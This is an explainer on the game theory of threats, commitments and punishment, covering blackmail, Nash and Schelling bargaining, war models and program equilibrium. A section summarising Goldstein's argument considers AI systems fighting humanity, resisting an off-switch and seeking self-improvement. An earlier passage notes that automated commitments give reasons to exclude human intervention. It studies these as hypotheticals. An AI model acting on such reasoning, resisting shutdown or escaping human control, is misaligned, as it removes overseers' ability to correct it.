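# Threats, commitments and punishment in bargaining between agents with different values

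## What threats, commitments and punishment mean in bargaining

Bargaining is how agents who want different things settle on a shared outcome, such as a price, a border or a division of some resource. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Each can make offers and declare what it will do if the others refuse. Some of these declarations are threats. If a threat works, the threatener gets its way without doing any harm, but if it fails, the threatener must either back down or do harm that usually leaves both sides worse off. Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a simple case of blackmail is enough to introduce it.

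### A blackmail case in numbers

A threatener demands 40 from a target. The target can hand over the 40 or refuse. If it refuses, the threatener can inflict a harm that costs the target 100 and costs the threatener itself 10, or it can let the matter drop. Both sides know all these numbers. Measured from where the two stood before the demand, the possible results are these:

| Outcome | Threatener | Target | Sum |
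|---|---|---|---|
| Target pays | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener drops the matter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener inflicts the harm | −10 | −100 | −110 |

Once the target has refused, harming it will not bring in the 40. A threatener that cares only about what it gets from then on compares −10 for carrying out the threat with 0 for dropping it, and drops it. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses, and the threatener gains nothing by making the threat. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result in a formal model, where a threatener that cannot bind itself cannot extract money with a threat that is costly to carry out.

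Now suppose the threatener commits itself beforehand, and the target sees it do so. It deposits 25 with a third party, who keeps the money if the target refuses and the threatener doesn't punish it. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 10 by punishing and 25 by relenting, so it would punish. The target would lose 40 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it pays. The threatener gets its deposit back and never spends the 10. Any deposit above 10 would have worked. With a smaller one, the threatener would still lose less by relenting than by punishing. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory on the odd fact that an agent can gain by making one of its own options worse.

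The target may do better by paying even if it isn't certain that the threatener will carry out the threat. If it thinks the probability is p, it expects to lose 100p by refusing, so paying 40 is better once p exceeds 0.4. The threatener also faces uncertainty, because some targets may refuse whatever it does. If a share q of them refuse, a threatener bound to carry out its threat gains an average of 40(1 − q) − 10q per attempt, which is positive until q reaches 0.8. It therefore still gains slightly on average when three in four targets refuse, even though each refusal destroys 110.

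### Threats, promises and warnings

A *threat*, in the strict sense, is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies, where doing the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. A threat is *credible* if the target has good reason to expect the threatener to go through with it. It is *carried out* if the threatener inflicts the harm because the target refused. *Punishment* is broader and covers harm that one agent does to another for refusing a demand or breaking a norm, whether or not anyone announced it first.

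A threat differs from a warning in that carrying out a threat would leave the speaker worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a trespasser. Telling him that you will call the police is a warning, since you would want to call them anyway, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. A speaker giving a warning truthfully describes what it already has reason to do, so it doesn't need a way to bind itself, though it may still have trouble getting the other side to believe it.

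A mortgage lender that says it will repossess a house is usually like the caller to the police, because it would want to do what it says. If the borrower owes 200 and the house will sell for 180, the lender recovers most of its money by taking the house, and would do so even if no future borrower heard of it. But if the house would sell for 20 and the legal proceedings cost 30, the lender would lose 10 on the repossession itself. Its letter to the borrower is then a threat, though the wording may be identical and the lender's rights are the same. Whether a demand is lawful or fair doesn't determine whether the speaker would want to act on it.

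A *promise* declares an intention to do something the other side wants, or to refrain from something it fears. As with a threat, the other side may doubt that the speaker will keep to it later. Most threats include a promise to leave the target alone if it pays. In the blackmail case, the threatener has no reason to break that promise, because harming a target that has paid would cost 10 and bring in nothing. The promise is harder to believe when the harm is profitable. Shavell and Spier find that the success of the threat then depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after collecting a payment.

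Extortion can be hard to tell apart from ordinary trade because in both, one side gives the other something and both end up better off than if they had failed to agree. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on the conditions under which extortion works, distinguishes them by the "default option", roughly what each agent would have done if it had pursued its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion begins with one side proposing to make the other worse off than the default. The line is blurry, according to the essay. A law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency counts as extortion by this definition if they would otherwise have walked past, but few people would object to the law for that reason.

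### Disagreement points and equilibria

The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if talks fail. Before the blackmailer commits to carrying out its threat, the disagreement point is 0 for each side. Afterwards it is −10 for the blackmailer and −100 for the target. The target would then rather pay anything up to 100 than refuse, and a demand for 40 looks moderate. The commitment moves the point from which the two sides measure their gains without creating any wealth.

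A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. Moving from the carried-out threat to either the payment or the original position is a Pareto improvement. Moving from the original position to the payment is not, because the target loses 40. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines conflict as any outcome from which a Pareto improvement is still possible, in settings where the agents' interests partly clash and partly agree. By this definition the carried-out threat is conflict but the payment is not, although the report also lists coercion and extortion as forms of conflict. The definition identifies waste but doesn't cover who ends up with the money, which may reasonably matter more to a target that has just paid 40.

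An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each agent, such that no agent would gain by changing its own plan alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the standard version, the Nash equilibrium, in terms of strategies that are best replies to each other. This definition allows threats that an agent wouldn't carry out, as the blackmail case shows. Suppose the unbound threatener plans to punish a refusal and the target plans to pay. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, because the target would lose 100 instead of 40, and the threatener already collects 40 without having to punish anyone. The two plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the threatener would abandon its plan if the target refused. To exclude such cases, game theorists use stricter definitions, which require each agent's plan to be its best choice from every point the game could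 reach, including points it never does reach. These definitions rule out the unbound agent's threat but still allow the bound agent's.

A stable pattern of behaviour can also lead to a bad result. In a *destructive equilibrium*, no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, though all of them would be better off under a different pattern.

### Chicken

Blackmail gives only one side a threat to make. The game of Chicken gives one to both. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to swerve or go straight. With illustrative payoffs (the row driver's first):

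| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does better to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two stable equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight at random one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred meetings on average. The payoffs alone don't determine which of the three the drivers will end up in.

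A commitment can settle who gives way. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins uses the usual example of a driver in a game of chicken who removes the steering wheel. The other driver will swerve, provided they can see that the wheel is gone and nobody can put it back. But both drivers can reason this way, and if each removes the wheel before seeing that the other has done so, they collide. The same problem arises in bargaining when agents commit to *incompatible demands*, which together exceed what there is to divide. If two agents have 100 to share and each is irrevocably committed to taking at least 60, both will get nothing.

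### How agents bind themselves

A *commitment* is a step that binds an agent to a later action, or leaves the agent worse off if it doesn't follow through. The deposit and the missing steering wheel are clear examples, but most real commitments are easier to escape.

Reputation is the most common reason to carry out a threat at a loss. A threatener that expects to meet more targets may accept a loss of 10 today because the next target, having heard about it, will pay 40. Schelling observes that the later target can be the same party, if the two expect to negotiate again. But if outsiders never learn what the threatener demanded or how the matter ended, backing down doesn't damage its reputation with them.

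A *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, can also delegate the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling gives the example of car insurance. A private citizen who threatens to sue over an accident is less convincing than an insurance company, which has to protect its standing in all its later claims. Contracts work by attaching a penalty to backing down, as the deposit did. Their weakness is that the target can offer money to whoever holds the deposit to release the threatener, so the target ends up bargaining with that third party instead.

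Automatic mechanisms remove the later choice. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Targets of threats also use such mechanisms. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door.

The developer of an AI agent has two more options. It could train the agent to follow through on whatever it declares, which amounts to delegating to a negotiator built to do so. Or it could open the agent's code to an audit so that the other side can check what the agent will do after a refusal. The audit is only as reliable as the assurance that the agent runs the audited code.

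A threatener can make a threat believable without making a commitment. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. Only the first two are commitments, because they change what the threatener can do or what it would lose by relenting. Leaving the victim unsure or appearing irrational works by raising the victim's estimate of p, which only has to exceed 0.4 in the blackmail case.

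An agent may also want to punish. Suppose the threatener has a *retributive preference*, a preference for another agent's loss that applies only after that agent has refused or broken a norm. If it values the target's loss at 15, punishing a refusal now nets it 5, and the threat is credible without any deposit. *Spite* is a preference for another agent's loss for its own sake. A spiteful agent that values the target's loss at 15 would gain 5 by harming the target even after payment, so the target has no reason to pay.

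### The commitment problem

Political scientists use a similar phrase, *commitment problem*, for nearly the reverse difficulty, in which parties cannot credibly bind themselves to keep a settlement because each will later have selfish reasons to break it. *Conflict*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, lists this among the main reasons why two sides fight when a negotiated settlement would have hurt both less. Hammond and colleagues cite a hypothesis about the First World War as the classic example. Under this hypothesis, Germany feared Russia's growing power, Russia could not bind itself not to use that power later, and German leaders preferred war to waiting.

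A greater ability to commit would help prevent the wars the political scientists describe, but it would also make threats like the blackmailer's more effective. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A victim who doubts that the attacker will unlock the files has little reason to pay, so, as Hammond and colleagues note, ransomware becomes more effective when the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data.

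### Why AI agents raise the question anew

People struggle to make credible commitments because they lose their nerve, forgive, and cannot show others what they are thinking. Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents may differ in each of these respects. An agent could carry out actions that depend on conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract. It could also commit to erasing private information it has seen, which people cannot do at will. Before dealing with it, other agents might read its code or run copies of it on many inputs to learn how it responds. Such agents could make *conditional commitments*, whose content depends on what the other agent has committed to.

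The same features make mistakes harder to undo. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to keep humans out. Hammond and colleagues pair the Dead Hand with an incident in the 2003 Iraq war, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead. The incident involved no threats, so it is evidence about the difficulty of stopping an automatic response, not about coercion. Much of Hammond and colleagues' case on commitment rests on theory and analogy. In February 2025, when they wrote, agents with real powers of commitment were not yet widespread, and mutual inspection of code had found no practical use.

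It is unclear whether inspection would favour the threatener or the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that if agents could read each other perfectly, the threatener might see that the target never gives in and leave it alone, or the target might see that the threatener always punishes refusal and give in.

Threats and commitments raise three questions. The first, about mechanism, is what makes a threat believable and what happens when both sides can make one. The second, about welfare, is when commitment does more to enable blackmail than to prevent it, since the commitment that extracts 40 from a blackmail victim can also deter the blackmailer. The third, about design, is which features of an agent's goals, training and instructions determine whether it backs down when a target refuses or inflicts the harm it threatened. A developer would want to know this because agents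 that all issue threats can differ in whether they carry them out.

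## Theory: bargaining when the parties can bind themselves

A deposit made the blackmailer's threat believable, and the same kind of step can move the price in an ordinary sale. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. Suppose the seller would take anything above $12,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, and each gives way only if they expect the other not to, so their interests alone don't determine the price. Now the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he can truthfully say he won't go higher. If the seller can see the bet, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

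### Giving up a choice

Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so anyone can commit to an offer just by saying them. If both sides know the worst terms the other would accept, whoever speaks first wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. But suppose the two bargain by letter, and the oath takes effect when the writer signs. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then both are bound to incompatible demands and there is no sale. It therefore helps a bargainer to be known to be unable to receive messages, because the other side's commitment can't deter him and the other side has to avoid committing itself.

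Real negotiators have weaker tools. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until they would throw out any leader who settled for much less than $2. The leaders have then lost the power to prevent a strike, and the employer knows it. Governments do something similar when they rouse public opinion before a negotiation. Schelling notes that neither side can be sure how strong such a commitment is, and that both sides may make one and risk being unable to retreat.

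Targets can also protect themselves from threats by giving up choices. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Under a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how he voted, so nobody can usefully threaten him over his vote. In tariff talks about cheese and cars, a delegation with no authority to discuss other goods is hard to threaten with a punitive tariff on something else.

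Schelling's account of binding oneself rests on examples. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he came up with the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He offered no general model of how often such tactics succeed or how much the bargainer loses when they fail.

### Nash's threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) had already presented a formal model of threats, in which the players reach an agreement rather than carry out their threats. Each player first chooses a threat and then states a demand. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The threats therefore determine the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over that point. When the players are dividing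 money and care only about the amount, they share the gains equally.

In the blackmail case, the solution has the target pay the threatener 45. Without an agreement, the threatener gets −10 and the target gets −100, so agreeing saves them 110 in total, and each gains 55. If the target can also bind itself to retaliate, losing 5 itself and taking 65 from the threatener, the disagreement payoffs become −75 and −105, and the payment falls to 15. In general, if the players have a total of S to divide and their disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the first player gets (S + d₁ − d₂)/2. A threat therefore helps the player who makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other player more.

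Nobody carries out a threat in this solution, because both players know everything relevant and can work out the settlement and agree to it immediately. An earlier version that Nash (1950) wrote for the RAND Corporation derives the solution both from general properties that a fair-minded theorist might demand of any solution and from a model of the negotiation. Neither derivation explains why a player would carry out a threat that has failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find this much less of a problem when players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

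In Nash's model, players commit to what they will do if talks fail, but they can still choose sensible demands. Schelling's players commit to the demands themselves, and his letter writers lose a sale they both wanted because their demands are incompatible.

### When both sides try to commit

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) works out how bad the outcome can be when both sides can try to commit. Two negotiators divide a pie of size 1. Each can stay flexible or, at a small cost c, try to commit to a share of its choosing. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. If only one side is committed, it gets its share and the other takes what is left. If neither is committed, suppose they split the pie evenly. If both are committed to shares that add up to more than 1, both get nothing.

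It is never worth paying to commit to half or less, because a flexible negotiator already gets half when the other side is flexible, and whatever the other side leaves when it is committed. So the only commitments worth considering are for more than half, and any two of those will clash if both succeed. A demand for 0.6 of the pie is then as sure to clash with the other side's demand as a demand for all of it, and brings in less when it works. Each negotiator therefore has two sensible options, staying flexible and trying to commit to the whole pie.

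With q = 0.8, the expected shares before subtracting c are these (the row negotiator's first):

| | Other stays flexible | Other tries for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| **Try for everything** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.18 |

A negotiator's expected share of 0.18 has two parts. It gets the whole pie if its own attempt succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It gets half if both attempts fail, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. Otherwise it gets nothing.

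Trying to commit raises a negotiator's expected share whatever the other side does, from 0.5 to 0.9 against a flexible opponent and from 0.1 to 0.18 against one that is also trying. So if the cost of trying, c, is below 0.08, both try. Both succeed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and the whole pie is then lost. Each negotiator expects 0.18 − c, when both could have had 0.5 if neither had tried.

For other values of q, trying to commit gains q/2 − c against a flexible opponent and q(1 − q)/2 − c against one that is also trying. The second gain is smaller, so both sides try whenever c is below q(1 − q)/2. Conflict then has probability q², and each side expects (1 − q²)/2 − c, so a more reliable commitment device leaves both worse off while both still try. At q = 0.5 they lose the pie a quarter of the time and expect about 0.375 each, while at q = 0.95 they lose it 90% of the time and expect less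 than 0.05 each.

The argument no longer holds when commitments never fail. At q = 1, a negotiator facing an opponent that is sure to commit can't win by committing too, so it gives in and saves the cost. The game becomes a version of Chicken with three equilibria. In two of them, one side takes everything and the other doesn't resist. In the third, each side tries to commit with probability 1 − 2c. With c = 0.01 that is 98% of the time, so they clash in about 96% of negotiations. At the same cost, trying to commit against an opponent that is also trying stops being worthwhile once q passes about 0.98, so the change comes slightly before commitments are certain to hold. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) concludes that when commitments are irrevocable, the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has nearly all the authority.

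In practice, q is the chance that neither the other side nor events will undo the commitment. Schelling describes negotiators who argue an opponent out of a position by showing that "productivity" or "proportionate contributions" can mean several things, which lets the opponent concede without seeming to. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives the example of a government that insists that each country's climate effort should be proportional to its net emissions per head. If new research finds that its own emissions per head are much higher than expected, the principle no longer supports its position, and the government can make concessions.

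### The cost of backing down

Ellingsen and Miettinen take q as given, and a negotiator whose attempt succeeds has no further decision to make. Vincent Crawford, who published the first formal model of Schelling's idea in 1982, let negotiators choose whether to back down. In his model, both sides announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns only its own penalty for backing down, then decides whether to do so.

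Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, studied nearly the same game, except that what each side would lose by backing down becomes public before anyone has to concede. His example is the dispute between the Indian government and the anti-corruption campaigner Anna Hazare over a new law. When the two sides announced their demands, nobody knew how public opinion would change. Rallies and polls soon showed that Hazare would lose far more support than the government by backing down, and the government gave way.

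Suppose the penalty for backing down is either zero or more than the whole pie, and each side independently has probability q of facing the high penalty. Two negotiators have been demanding shares that add up to exactly 1, and one of them, whose share is a, switches to demanding nearly everything. If its penalty turns out to be zero, it can back down and still collect a. If its penalty turns out to be high, it is stuck with its demand, and it gets nearly 1 if the other side is free to back down and nothing if the other side is stuck too. Its expected share when stuck is therefore about 1 − q, so the larger demand gives it a larger expected share if 1 − q is greater than a.

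In any split, someone has half or less, so whenever q is below one half, at least one negotiator gains by overreaching and no peaceful split is stable. If the split is even and q = 0.3, the greedy demand yields about 0.56 on average, compared with 0.5 from accepting the split. At q = 0.8 it yields only 0.26, so the even split can hold. This fits Crawford's finding that agreement without conflict is usually possible when the cost of retreat is likely to be high, and that some risk of conflict is unavoidable when the cost is likely enough to be low. Even at high values of q, Dutta finds another equilibrium in which both sides overreach, and with probability q² they both lose everything.

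An even split can survive at q = 0.8 in Dutta's model, though not in Ellingsen and Miettinen's, because a negotiator who demands half may be unable to back down, which makes it risky for the other side to ask for more. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, committing to that demand costs c. Each side would rather save the money and rely on the other's moderation, but once both do so, neither has any protection against a demand for everything. A small charge for making commitments therefore removes the moderate ones first.

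Much also depends on whether a larger demand makes it harder for the opponent to concede. Suppose one side demands 0.8 and the other 0.6, and both face the same cost of retreat, 0.3. Conceding would leave the first with 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is better than nothing. It would leave the second with 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the second holds out and wins. The first side loses because its larger demand left the second too little to make conceding worthwhile. Each side therefore wants to demand somewhat less than the other, and their demands fall until they are compatible. Dutta shows that conflict disappears if the shared cost can take any value in a continuous range and each side observes it with a very small error. If the two sides' costs are independent, conflict disappears provided high costs are common enough.

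In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, a side that backs down from its demand suffers a penalty that grows with the size of its concession, and both sides know the penalties from the start. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) combines this assumption with repeated rounds of demands. If the two demands add up to d more than the total available, a side that concedes gives up d and also suffers a penalty that rises with d. If neither concedes, they start again after a delay.

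Suppose there is a single round, in which a negotiator who backs down by d loses k₁d if it is the first and k₂d if it is the second. Suppose also that their demands add up to exactly the whole, that the first negotiator's share is a, and that it asks for e more. It can credibly refuse to back down only if retreating would leave it with less than nothing, which requires e to be above a/k₁. The second negotiator will give way only if that leaves it with something, which requires e to be below (1 − a)/(1 + k₂). Some value of e meets both conditions if a is below k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂), so no share below that level is stable. The same reasoning for the second negotiator sets an upper limit on a.

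If the negotiators' costs of retreating, k₁ and k₂, are both 1, the first negotiator's share can be anything from a third to two thirds. If both are 10, the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. If the first negotiator's cost is 20 and the second's is 10, the first gets between 0.65 and 0.68. The negotiator who would lose more by retreating gets the larger share. As both costs grow, the range narrows toward a single division, which is two thirds to one third when the first negotiator's cost is twice the second's.

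In the full model, the division also depends on each side's patience. Dutta gets immediate agreement by assuming that the bargainers know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both would want to renegotiate. Without that assumption, both sides can delay agreement by opening with extreme demands and softening them over time.

How long a commitment lasts also matters. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), two sides take turns proposing a division, and both can make a new commitment before every round. There is no conflict in this model. The proposer has no use for a commitment, since it can choose what to offer. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather give than wait for the next round. If a round's delay shrinks the pie by 10%, the first proposer gets about 0.47 of it, compared with about 0.53 in the standard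 model without commitments. The two sides agree immediately because commitments expire and both know whose turn it is to propose. Miettinen and Perea expect that waste would return if commitments carried over into later rounds. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on the subject.

In all of these models, commitment can destroy what the parties are bargaining over, but the conditions under which this happens differ. A device that locks in any demand with a fixed probability leads to frequent conflict. If the parties can still back down, but face a penalty that depends on how far apart their demands are, the same ambitions can end in a prompt agreement that favours the side with more to lose by backing down. For anyone building a commitment device, whether it rules out retreat completely may matter more than how strong it is.

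### More than two parties

The voting rule matters once there are more than two parties. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, each of three or more players can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than some share. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, and a successful commitment lasts only until the end of the round. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, everyone loses something by waiting for another round.

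If every player has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. Equilibria without delay exist only if commitments are very likely to hold and the group is small. Larger groups make delay harder to avoid because a deal can meet one stubborn member's demand but often can't meet two. As a rough illustration, suppose each responder tries to commit to a share so large that a deal can accommodate only one of them, and each attempt holds independently with probability 0.2. At least two commitments hold, blocking the deal, 4% of the time with two responders and 56% of the time with nine.

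Miettinen and Vanberg find that relaxing unanimity just enough for one dissenter to be outvoted removes delay from every stationary equilibrium (one in which players don't condition on past rounds). The proposer then needs only enough votes to pass the division and will seek them from the players who demand the least. A player that commits to demanding a large share is likely to be left out and get nothing, so the players compete to demand less.

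Miettinen and Vanberg have the European Union and NATO in mind, and they describe President Erdoğan's public statements before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO as consistent with this kind of commitment. But a unanimity rule also protects people by guaranteeing that every decision is a Pareto improvement over the status quo, whereas a majority can agree quickly on something that harms the rest. The model leaves out that harm by design, and it assumes that immediate agreement is always the efficient outcome. Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo showed in 2002 that when the amount to be divided changes over time, unanimity is always efficient and majority rule may not be, because a proposer can win a majority for a poor deal now even when the group as a whole would gain by waiting.

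### Imitating a stubborn opponent

The models so far assume that each side knows what sort of agent it faces. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model adds a small chance that an opponent is obstinate and will never accept less than a certain share. A flexible negotiator can then hold out in the hope that the other side will take it for an obstinate one. It can do this without a deposit or an audience, as long as the other side is unsure which kind it faces.

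Suppose the only possible obstinate type insists on a share of 0.6, each side has a 1% chance of being that type, and each day's delay reduces what a negotiator will eventually get by 1%. Two flexible negotiators both demand 0.6. Conceding today yields 0.4. Waiting a day loses about 0.004 but gains 0.2 if the other side concedes. So each is willing to keep waiting if the other has about a 2% chance of conceding each day, and in equilibrium each concedes at random at that rate. The longer one side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, and after about 230 days without a concession each would be certain that the other was obstinate.

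Most such disputes end much sooner, after about 25 days on average. But each flexible negotiator expects only 0.4 of the pie, the amount it could have had by conceding on the first day, so delay wastes a fifth of the pie. This figure assumes there is only one obstinate type to imitate. With several, negotiators would also have to decide how stubborn to appear.

Miettinen and Perea write that rational players mimic stubbornness to force concessions, which causes delay and affects the final division. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found in 2002 that this effect may vanish if the negotiators have good outside options, because a flexible negotiator then has a reason to leave when a stubborn one would stay.

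### Private information and shifting power

Political scientists face the same puzzle with war. War destroys things, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard account of why rational leaders might fail to reach one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, illustrates the model with simple numbers. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, a fifth of the resources are destroyed, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6, and B the rest, leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

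This range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, A puts its own chance of victory at 70%, and B puts its own at 60%. A then values war at 0.56 and B values it at 0.48, so they would need at least 1.04 in total to accept a deal, but there is only 1 to share. With this level of destruction, the range is empty whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. They could in principle correct the error by sharing what they know, but each gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can trust what the other says.

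The commitment problem can also prevent a settlement when the two sides' relative power is about to change, even if both know everything. If the resources yield 1 in each of five periods, and a war now would settle who gets them in all five, fighting now is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 to A. If A waits one period, its chance of winning a later war falls to 20%, and from then on B has no reason to give A more than 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per period. Even if B hands over everything in the first period, A ends up with 1 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.64, so it prefers to fight. B would be willing to promise A 0.5 in every period, which would give each side 2.5 in total instead of the 2 it expects from war, but A has no reason to believe that B will keep that promise once B is strong.

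This argument depends on how fast power shifts. If A's power declined a little at a time, B could compensate A for each small loss as it occurred, and Goldstein cites Fearon for the view that gradual shifts may leave room for bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines a related difficulty. When two states dispute high ground or a weapons programme, whichever gains it also becomes stronger in the next negotiation, so a concession now can lead to further demands.

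Much of this work implicitly assumes that the parties can bind themselves in some ways, for instance that a state will attack if its final offer is rejected. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, checked what happens without such assumptions. In their model, a state that can withdraw an offer after hearing it accepted does not come back and ask for more, and it can do best by honouring the deal. Letting a state go on bargaining when it was supposed to fight changes behaviour, though the difference shrinks as the parties become more patient.

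### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein uses the model to ask whether AI systems and humanity would fight. He considers future systems that have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as human states. He argues that the usual reasons for expecting a settlement would be weak.

Humans and AI systems would each find it hard to estimate their chances of winning a conflict. Tests of AI capabilities don't translate into odds of winning, the two have never fought a war, and nobody can read an AI system's plans from its internal workings with much confidence. Goldstein notes that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, so he also gives reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may weigh evidence differently from people, and many people may keep assuming that AI systems will always be docile, which amounts to putting humanity's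 chance of winning at 100%.

Power would also be shifting, perhaps quickly, as developers trained larger systems and AI systems helped to improve their successors. Humanity would be in A's position in the five-period example, unable to trust a promise from a party that would soon be much stronger. Some of the obvious subjects for a bargain would themselves shift power, since an AI system would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise on such matters would be unusually hard.

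His third concern is how far a war would spread once it had begun. He describes a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

| | Other fights a limited war | Other fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but with these payoffs a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies often manage this by stopping at a line that both recognise, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. Schelling called these focal points. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so many of the familiar lines would have no equivalent on their side.

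The argument concerns what would follow if such systems existed, and it doesn't give a probability of war. It also assumes that a rising power can't bind its future self, which fits states better than AI systems. If AI systems could make promises that others could verify, shifting power would be less of a problem. To improve the conditions for a bargain, Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, more points of similarity between AI systems and people, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. A limit on growth would help because humanity would no longer have to rely on a stronger party's promise, but every developer would have to comply, and each would gain by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it.

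## Theory: agents that can read each other's programs, and the race to commit first

Schelling's letter writers lose their sale because each signs without knowing what the other has signed. They could avoid this if each commitment depended on the other and each writer could check the other's before acting. Computer programs are well suited to this because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Game theorists study this with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts on the player's behalf.

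### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. With illustrative payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
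| **Refuse** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both refuse and get 1. Now suppose each submits a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. The texts match, so both share and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program refuses and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. This works even if the players interact only once.

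### What the folk theorem allows

The same device works in any game. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when all the others act to minimize its payoff. With two players, this is also the most each can guarantee itself. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −1 in Chicken, because the other driver can always go straight, and then the best reply is to swerve. For any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point, the players can all submit the same program, which checks whether all the submitted texts match. If they do, each player plays its part in the combination. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its threat point.

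Tennenholtz proves that players can get a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies can produce those payoffs and each player gets at least their threat-point payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems, and had long known similar ones for games that the same players repeat, where fear of later punishment deters players from deviating. With programs, the result holds even if the game is played only once.

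Under the theorem, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the program game even where it isn't one in the ordinary game, as when both drivers swerve in Chicken. Much worse outcomes can be equilibria too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one program could always share while the other shares at random only 40% of the time, giving their owners average payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2. The exploited owner can't gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then not share, leaving that owner with a payoff of 1.

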